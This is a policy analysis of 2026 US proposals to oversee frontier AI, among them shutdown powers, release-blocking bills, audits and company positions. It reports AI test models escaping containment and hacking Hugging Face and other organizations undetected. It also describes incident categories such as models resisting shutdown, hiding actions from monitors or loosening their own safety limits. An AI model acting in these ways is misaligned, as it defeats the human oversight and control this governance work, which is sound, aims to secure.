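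An incident at Anthropic led to the task force's first action. A model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". No law required companies to report such incidents, so the warning's effect, as with GPT-5.6, depended on what companies thought officials might do to them.

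The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology. The period ends on 12 February 2027, after the new Congress has taken office. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the president's science advisers would write a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The report will therefore cover biological risks, which the June order's definition of a covered model leaves out.

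Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael would build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton would run a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

Clayton might also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. But that body works because federal law makes most brokers join it and it can fine or expel them. Without such a law for AI, a developer expelled by the industry's body could keep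 releasing models.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

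The commitments are still voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but not for completing the audits. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release several models before anyone had checked its controls. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, despite its gaps, would have required an audit every six months and let the government license the auditors.

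## Proposals to stop dangerous models after the July 2026 OpenAI incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without a person directing them. Anthropic then announced that its own test models had hacked other organizations in three incidents, which the company had failed to detect for months. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats cited both announcements in a letter to Speaker Johnson and called for immediate hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

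OpenAI's blueprint, the CAISI bill and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would not have let the government directly block a model because of a test result. The incident pushed many lawmakers further, toward compulsory incident reports and mandatory testing before deployment, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A bill to let the government shut models down followed within two days, and by mid-September senators from both parties were discussing a power to block releases.

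The proposals also had causes other than the incident. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the shutdown bill, cited the White House's restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June as well. A published copy of his bill carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so he already had the idea when news of the incident brought it attention. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders that "multiple whistleblower accounts" and the summer's incidents required a strong response. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went beyond stopping individual models and unveiled a bill on 23 September to ban artificial superintelligence altogether, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

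### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require companies to be able to turn off their most powerful AI systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Lieu introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous calendar year. It can also cover a company that builds a product on someone else's model.

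The secretary would act through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to write rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut down the whole system. The bill authorizes no money for this work.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A covered incident is one in which a model interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its capabilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A model's unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

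The bar is low in one respect, because most of these incidents can qualify without harming anyone. For example, a deployed agent that loosened one of its own safety restrictions without permission would qualify. The main limit on the secretary is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a minor lapse should not justify a full shutdown.

In another respect the standard is strict, because the incident must already have happened, and outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". A laboratory finding that a model could cause a disaster would not be enough.

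Supporters described a broader power than the bill contains. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill uses the words "credible risk" in the part about the range of measures that companies must be able to take, but the part that lets the secretary issue orders requires an incident.

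This matters for the two cases the sponsors gave as reasons for the bill. Lieu's office said the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models in June. But the office attributed the shutdown to the models' hacking abilities, not to anything the models had done, so the bill would not have given officials a better legal basis for it.

The OpenAI case is harder to decide because the models were undergoing a test when they escaped, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion for structured testing applied. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left that environment when they attacked Hugging Face. The government has the better argument, but it shouldn't have to win it during an emergency. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends when a model escapes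 its test environment.

Companies would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, so the deadline would not start while an incident went unnoticed. The House Democrats wrote that OpenAI's model had reportedly roamed the internet undetected for days.

An order would take effect before any appeal, and asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend it. Suppose a criminal uses the example model for a cyberattack its developer did not intend, causing $100 million in damage, and the secretary orders a shutdown on day 50. The company has until day 52 to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to reply, until day 57 at the latest, and no reply counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington until day 110. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

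That is hard on a company that has done nothing wrong, but it is fairer than what happened in June, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and OpenAI had no order to challenge. The secretary would need a ground that Congress had written into law and would have to report the reasons for the order to Congress, and judges might examine those reasons.

The bill would have the least effect on models with downloadable weights, because a company can't shut down other people's copies. The definition of a covered company also refers to offering a system through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, which might leave out a developer that only publishes weights. CISA would have to consider how developers distribute their weights when it updated the definitions, so it could add those developers then.

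Moran argued that keeping control of AI was compatible with advancing it. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, went further, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expected developers that could shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets. This is a good argument for requiring developers to have that ability, since a bank would want to know that its supplier can stop a faulty agent. It is a weaker argument for the government's shutdown power, because the bank might also worry that an official could turn off a system it relies on. Foreign governments already had that worry. Politico noted a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology.

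Senator Kennedy of Louisiana offered an alternative that would avoid this objection. According to Everett and Gold, he planned in mid-September to ask the Senate for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. The switch would help when a company wants to stop its model but lacks the means, though not when the company and the government disagree about whether to stop it.

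### A duty of care and a power to block

The most important talks were between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, because Thune decided what reached the Senate floor and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. The three had published no text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the terms under discussion, citing a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

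The bill would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get.

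Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. This would complement the power to block a release, because the secretary could ask the developer of a worrying model for evidence and treat a poor answer as a reason to block it. Developers still wouldn't need approval before every release, but they would have to supply some of the evidence, which would help an agency with few testers of its own.

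Cruz described the bill on X as dealing with catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill limited to those risks would not have covered the July incident, a cyberattack by models outside their developer's control, even though that incident had made senators want a bill.

### Warner's board and its early access

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote two bills over the summer, the second more demanding than the first. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described the first on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident. That bill would have required government testing of the most advanced models before deployment, but left the reporting of safety incidents voluntary.

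Under that bill, S. 5061, developers would have had to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the penalty for failing to comply would have been at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by how well it performs tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The definition includes models that someone could modify to reach that level, so a developer could not avoid the rule by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

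Warner's September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. Developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

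The notice period had more than doubled, incident reports had become compulsory, and a civilian board had replaced the NSA as the body that sees the model. Lori Trahan had recently told a meeting in Washington that she put her own bill's safety work in the Commerce Department because it would be "out in the open where the public can see it".

The reported terms of Warner's bill do not let the board refuse a release. The board would see the model early, and the developer could release it after 45 days. Like OpenAI's plan, the bill would require evaluation without a veto, but it would also set a fixed minimum wait and binding standards.

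The standards could have some of the effect of a veto. If the board banned the release of models with serious unfixed cyber flaws, a developer would break the law by launching one. A court order could stop the launch, but a fine would only make it more expensive. Companies could presumably challenge a standard in court, as they can with most federal rules, but they could not appeal decisions about individual models, because the board would not make any.

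### Cantwell's audit before release

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October that is stricter about releases than Warner's bill. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) proposes barring developers from releasing a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal safety standards. NIST would write the standards, which would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, AI systems that improve themselves, and agents that escape from secure test environments.

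The last item responds directly to the summer's incidents. It would let NIST set standards for how companies contain a model during testing, so the framework is better suited to those incidents than a rule that applies only on release.

The government would share the testing with outside experts. An aide to the committee's Democrats said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that testing whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while private testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators. Testing would be "continuous" and would carry on after release.

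The framework comes close to requiring government approval, since a model could not be released until an independent auditor approved it under standards written by the government. Leaving the decision to an auditor would make it harder for a president to delay a particular company's model for political reasons, but it could also bring back the problem of lenient auditors that Bullock saw in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Cantwell's principles do not specify who would choose and pay the auditor.

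The framework has no legislative text and might turn into more than one bill. The aide said that later discussions would settle enforcement, which could include civil or criminal penalties. A bill would also have to specify where a developer that failed its audit could appeal.

Cantwell's position had changed more than Warner's. Earlier in 2026 she had co-sponsored S. 3952, Todd Young's bill to write the federal testing center into law and have it develop voluntary standards. By October she wanted the standards to be mandatory, and models to have to meet them before release.

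### The example model under the four proposals

The table is based on the assumptions that each proposal covers the model and this kind of cyber risk, and that the developer gives the testers access on day 0 under each one. Only Warner's bill is known to set a date for this access.

| Proposal | Day 30 | Day 40 and after |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer releases the model. | The testers report the risk, but Homeland Security can't order a shutdown until an incident happens. |
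| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks | The developer releases the model, unless the government already has grounds to block it. | The government has grounds to block the model, but it is already public. |
| Warner's bill | The developer has to wait until day 45. | The board learns of the risk five days before the launch. It can't refuse, but the launch may break one of its standards. |
| Cantwell's framework | The model stays unreleased because no auditor has confirmed that it meets the standards. | The model stays unreleased until the developer fixes the flaw, if the standards require that. |

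The effect of the proposal in the Senate talks is the least certain. It would reportedly let officials block a model's release, but a law worded that way might not let them withdraw a model already on sale. The negotiators would need to cover withdrawal explicitly or require developers to wait for the tests before release.

Warner's bill includes a waiting period before release but gives officials no power to stop a model. The talks included that power, apparently without a waiting period. Combining the two would have let an official stop the example model between day 40 and day 45, before anyone could download it, without either side having to accept approval for every model. The shutdown bill would complement both because it covers models that pass every test and then behave unexpectedly.

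### Cruz's objection on 29 September

Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. The same day, President Trump and AI executives signed their voluntary accord at the White House.

Warner said he had made the bill "as pared down as possible" and that every member he had spoken to in either party thought Congress needed to act. He accepted that national security, AI's effects on jobs and companies' liability for their agents also needed attention, but thought Congress might lose the chance to address them if it got safety wrong. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves at the expense of shareholders' profits. Andy Kim of New Jersey acknowledged that some companies had taken steps to address the risks. He saw Warner's bill as one part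 of a comprehensive approach to keeping control of AI.

Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

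Cruz's complaint about haste was reasonable on procedural grounds. Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator without a committee vote or a recorded floor vote. But Cruz controlled the committee that could have given such a bill a proper hearing, and he had canceled an AI markup before the August recess to focus on child safety.

Cruz's complaint about authority is harder to assess, because the bill he was negotiating might let the government refuse a release, which Warner's board could not do. He was therefore considering a stronger power than the one he objected to. His objection makes more sense if he was worried about the standards. A board that writes binding rules for an industry can affect every developer at once, while a power to block one model affects one company, which can go to court.

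The phrase "independent judges" probably refers to the courts, which would fit the reported terms of the talks. If the government could block a model before going to court, the model would stay off the market while a judge heard the company's appeal. If the government had to persuade a judge first, the developer could release the model in the meantime unless the court acted very quickly. Under Warner's 45-day wait, officials would have five days after the testers' report on the example model to get a court order. That might be enough for a temporary order if the evidence was clear, but a full trial would take far longer.

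Requiring a judge's agreement first would better protect companies from political abuse and might help the law survive a free-speech challenge. But allowing the government to act first would better protect the public when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. Congress could combine the two by letting an official impose a delay of a week or two and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

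Other Republicans wanted less from Congress than Cruz did. Thom Tillis of North Carolina suggested that companies should work out which rules they could accept, perhaps leading to a certification like the international standards for quality management. Speaker Johnson promised to keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. Josh Hawley disagreed with his party's leaders, as he had all year, and wrote in The Washington Post that day that models should undergo mandatory national security testing before deployment.

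### Why the bipartisan talks stalled

A deal still looked close on 10 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far to go and that Cantwell had made her concerns public. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The committee could not take up the bill until the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

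Stan identified the choice of tester as the main dispute. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The choice mattered because a decision to block a model needs evidence that can stand up in court. If the developer or a firm it had hired ran the tests, the government would depend on them for that evidence. To run the tests itself, the government would need many more testers than CAISI had.

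The second dispute was over state laws, which the draft under discussion would have overridden, as Cruz wanted. Cantwell opposed that if the federal standard was too weak, Roll Call reported, and she rejected a "light-touch" approach in general. The safety groups that wrote to the Senate on 16 September also wanted states to keep the right to set stricter rules. A strong blocking power might have persuaded some of these opponents to accept preemption, but the negotiators had not agreed on how strong it would be, so nobody could judge whether it would justify giving up state laws.

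Cantwell, who led the Democrats on the committee that would have to approve the bill, had given the negotiators feedback in the past but was not part of the talks. Her absence made an agreement harder because Klobuchar could accept terms that Cantwell did not support.

Republicans also had little political reason to hurry. Thune called the bill "the right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". It built on legislation that he and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their party's policy lunch on 15 September. The day before, Trump had written that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and the export controls on Anthropic gave that claim some support.

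### After the November election

Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if AI caused a catastrophe before then, and otherwise to take up the subject in the lame-duck session. None of the four proposals had become law by early December.

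The election changed who will decide on these proposals. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda and Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, a former chair of the committee, is in line to lead it again. As chair, she could hold hearings on her own framework and choose which bill the committee considers, and Warner would no longer need Cruz to schedule a markup. In the House, Lieu, whose bill already has a Republican sponsor, will be in the majority.

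Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A bill requiring every frontier model to pass an audit before release would have difficulty winning those votes while Trump opposes general rules for developers. A power to block particular models, subject to quick court review, has a better chance, since Cruz and Thune had been willing to discuss it and the administration had already restricted models without it. Cantwell's aide said the senator also intended to develop bipartisan legislation, and Cantwell will have to decide whether to offer Republicans some preemption of state law in return for their support.

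## What OpenAI, Anthropic and the other AI companies asked for

No leading AI company is known to have asked Congress in 2026 to require government approval of every frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted mandatory outside testing but disagreed about what should happen after a bad result. OpenAI's June blueprint left the decision to the developer, while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model.

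Their later actions fit this contrast poorly. In September, OpenAI supported Senate talks that might have produced a strong power to block models. In October, Politico published a draft bill in which Anthropic had made such a power very hard to use.

### Anthropic's request for a power to block models

In June, after President Trump signed the order on voluntary review, Anthropic published a policy framework and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, both titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic asked for the government to have "legal authority to block or deter" a model's release when there is a significant danger of catastrophe. The company wanted this authority to go beyond current law and the proposals then before Congress. It also wanted fines based on a developer's worldwide revenue and increased for repeated violations.

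The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Obernolte–Trahan draft. They would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover companies that spend heavily on AI but have not yet earned much from it, which the Obernolte–Trahan draft would leave out.

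Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI systems that worsen the other three risks by automating AI research. They would publish a summary of the results and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared this with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration and wrote that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". His proposals are milder than the comparison suggests. The agency must approve new aircraft designs, but the government would not have to approve a model before its release. A third party would have to test each model, and the government could block one if it judged the risks unacceptable in light of that test. In the running example, the testers' report on day 40 could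 justify withdrawing the model, even though the developer had already released it.

Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorized and inspected. He wanted protection against political favoritism, and he thought more aggressive rules might become necessary if models came to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes. He also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals.

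Anthropic had its own reasons to publish a plan that month. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was preparing for a stock market listing, fighting the Pentagon in court, and watching Congress negotiate over state AI laws. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed its export controls. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to get US approval before foreign nationals could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an unprecedented use of export law. Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block models, but with safeguards against abuse that the export controls lacked.

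By July, disagreements with Anthropic had put a bill from Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a Punchbowl story. Anthropic wanted a stricter bill that would make companies disclose their systems' risks to the public. But it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions, which are orders to do something or stop doing it. It is unclear whether the department would have had to go to a judge each time.

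### The draft bill of October 2026

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices and that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a system of independent evaluators that would register with the Commerce Department and check the companies' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves.

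To stop a developer, the department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Judges often give some weight to an agency's technical findings, but under Anthropic's draft the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

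The draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, and would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. It would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including California's SB 53, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

Although Cimino called the draft a translation of the June framework, it is weaker in several places.

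| | Anthropic's June proposals | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified evaluators, working to standards set by governments and industry | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | The government can block or deter deployment in light of an outside assessment | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal judge |
| Degree of risk | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above a fixed threshold |
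| State laws | Congress overrides them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Congress overrides those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

Anthropic can point to a sentence in the June framework suggesting that lawmakers might begin with a lighter approach and adapt it as models advanced and evaluators gained experience. But Hashim notes that under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law to strengthen the approach.

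### The example model in front of a judge

Suppose the tester in the running example is an evaluator the developer has hired. The developer releases the model on day 30. On day 40 the evaluator finds the serious cyber risk and, if it considers the risk imminent, has until day 43 to tell the Commerce Department. If the department then needs ten days to confirm the finding and write its petition, it files on day 53, and the model stays on sale until the judge rules.

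The department could easily lose. The evaluator has found only that the model could help someone carry out a serious attack, so the developer's lawyers would say that no harm is imminent. The department could answer that an attack will eventually happen once millions of people can use such a model. A judge who owed the department no deference might still ask for evidence of a particular attacker or target, and by the time officials had it, it could be too late to prevent the attack.

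Faster testing would help, but less than it would if officials had a power they could use directly. If the evaluator finishes on day 25, the department might not hear until day 28, two days before the release. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, but the department would find it harder to build an independent case in two days about a model that only the evaluator has examined.

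Cimino compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the labor secretary can ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without first notifying the employer. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that this means stopping the danger first and arguing later, which is what Mowshowitz wanted for AI.

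Mowshowitz also thought workplace accidents were the wrong comparison, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. A court can reasonably balance a factory's losses against the risk of an injury, but balancing a company's lost sales against a small chance of an enormous disaster is much harder, particularly when the law has no rule for weighing the disaster.

### The backlash and Anthropic's reply

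Safety advocates were angrier about this draft than about most industry proposals, partly because they had expected better of Anthropic. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company, long seen as promoting safety, as now on the defensive. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Calvin noticed that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Many judges would consider both anyway, because they normally weigh the public interest before granting an injunction. But a developer's lawyers could cite the one-sided list in the law.

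He also argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a frontier model. That is plausible for the states, since the draft would close off their courts. The effect on federal power is less clear. Cimino wrote that the new procedure would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, but that is hard to reconcile with a rule that no other agency or official may suspend a model. A final bill would have to specify which prevails.

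Charlie Bullock expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. He had made a similar complaint about the auditors in the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The problem would be worse under Anthropic's draft, because evaluators would have no license for the government to revoke. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, thought that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time."

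Hashim called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. He found its timing especially hard to excuse after a summer of rogue AI incidents. But he credited Anthropic with better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Cimino replied to the critics within days. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would rewrite it. The new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He added that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a bill that put no limits on state or federal regulation.

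Cimino offered less on the blocking power. He defended the courts' role as a guard against abuse but agreed that the standard "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the aim was to let the department go to court "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". The draft gives that assessment no special weight, so here too the text needed more work than he promised.

Cimino defended the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds by noting that Anthropic had taken them from California law, though he thought it was probably time to review them. But high thresholds do more damage in Anthropic's draft, because there they determine when the government may step in, whereas California uses them to decide which dangers a company must plan for and report.

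Mowshowitz considered the promised changes an improvement, but still objected that Anthropic had circulated a draft that was not the "very strong federal standard" the company had always said should come before any override of state laws.

### Amodei's move toward regulating development

While Anthropic was circulating rules for releasing models, Amodei was becoming more worried about what happens before release. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to make their models more capable at a slower rate so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wanted companies to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and he asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally agree to slow down. Cimino said these ideas were too new for the October draft.

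On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Amodei outlined legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had already started working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also disclosed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

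Embedded evaluators could make more difference to the example model than the whole court procedure. They could examine it during training, weeks before day 0, and might find the cyber flaw in time for the developer to fix it before the planned release. They would still need someone with the power to act if the developer ignored them.

Amodei also changed direction on state laws, writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with every federal rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both points. The new position is much closer to Anthropic's June request than to its October draft, but it is an outline, and no revised bill from the company had been reported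 by early December.

### OpenAI from July to September

In July, OpenAI mostly asked for a predictable process. On 15 July, six days after the public launch of GPT-5.6, the company's chief global affairs officer wrote that developers were understandably having their models tested before the federal framework was ready, but needed "a consistent and repeatable approach". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) again asked for federal testing built around CAISI, along with independent audits and incident reports. He called Obernolte and Trahan's work "a productive step forward" without endorsing all of it, and warned states against conducting highly technical reviews themselves.

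Altman was more cautious when he visited Washington two weeks later. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), drawing on a Politico report, says that he did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting of frontier models but thought it important for the government to be able to test models with new levels of capability. OpenAI had already asked in its blueprint for such tests to be mandatory, so either Altman was less committed to them than his staff or he took "vetting" to mean approval.

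Seven weeks after asking Congress not to require approval, Altman was in Washington, where reporters also asked him when OpenAI would release its next model. "Not sure," he replied. "That's part of what we're here to talk about."

Then on 9 September OpenAI published a statement that seemed to go much further. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests to lawmakers. A gate controlled by the government would be a form of approval.

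OpenAI's own text does not ask for that. Lehane uses the word "gate" for a safeguard OpenAI had introduced for its model Astra. Staff had to evaluate the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matched what people intended, before it could be used more widely inside the company. OpenAI runs this gate itself, and the gate controls internal use, not public release. On federal law, Lehane refers readers to the June blueprint, which rejects a government veto.

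The September statement therefore builds on OpenAI's June position. Lehane expressed more urgency and was willing to accept legislation that was "not exactly what we would have designed". He wanted developers to monitor their models for misaligned behavior and to give prompt written notice to any organization whose systems a model had broken into. He also endorsed two California bills on outside assessors and auditors, although in July he had warned about too much technical review by states. He still preferred a federal system.

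Lehane also wrote that governments should establish shared "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop, a new idea that could eventually matter more than approval or testing before release. If a law made those bars binding, a government could halt a model during training, which is a greater power than refusing its release. Lehane did not say who would enforce the bars or whether companies could disagree, so it is too early to count this as support for a veto.

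Altman took a similar position on 14 September. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI was already writing "explicit safety cases", or documented arguments that a step is safe, before training runs it expected to increase capability significantly.

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI remained the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were skeptical and thought the talks risked letting the industry police itself. OpenAI's support does not mean it accepted every term, but it evidently did not see a possible government power to block model releases as a reason to abandon the talks.

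### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, said much less. None is reported to have replied directly to OpenAI's blueprint, and none is known to have taken a clear public position in 2026 on whether Congress should require government approval. Their conduct shows what they accepted voluntarily, but a public statement would be better evidence of what they would accept by law.

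Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test their models. Google's chief executive also signed the White House accord in September, but Microsoft did not. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published a paper in July that Lehane praised in a passage on international standards. Google's view of an American release rule remains unclear.

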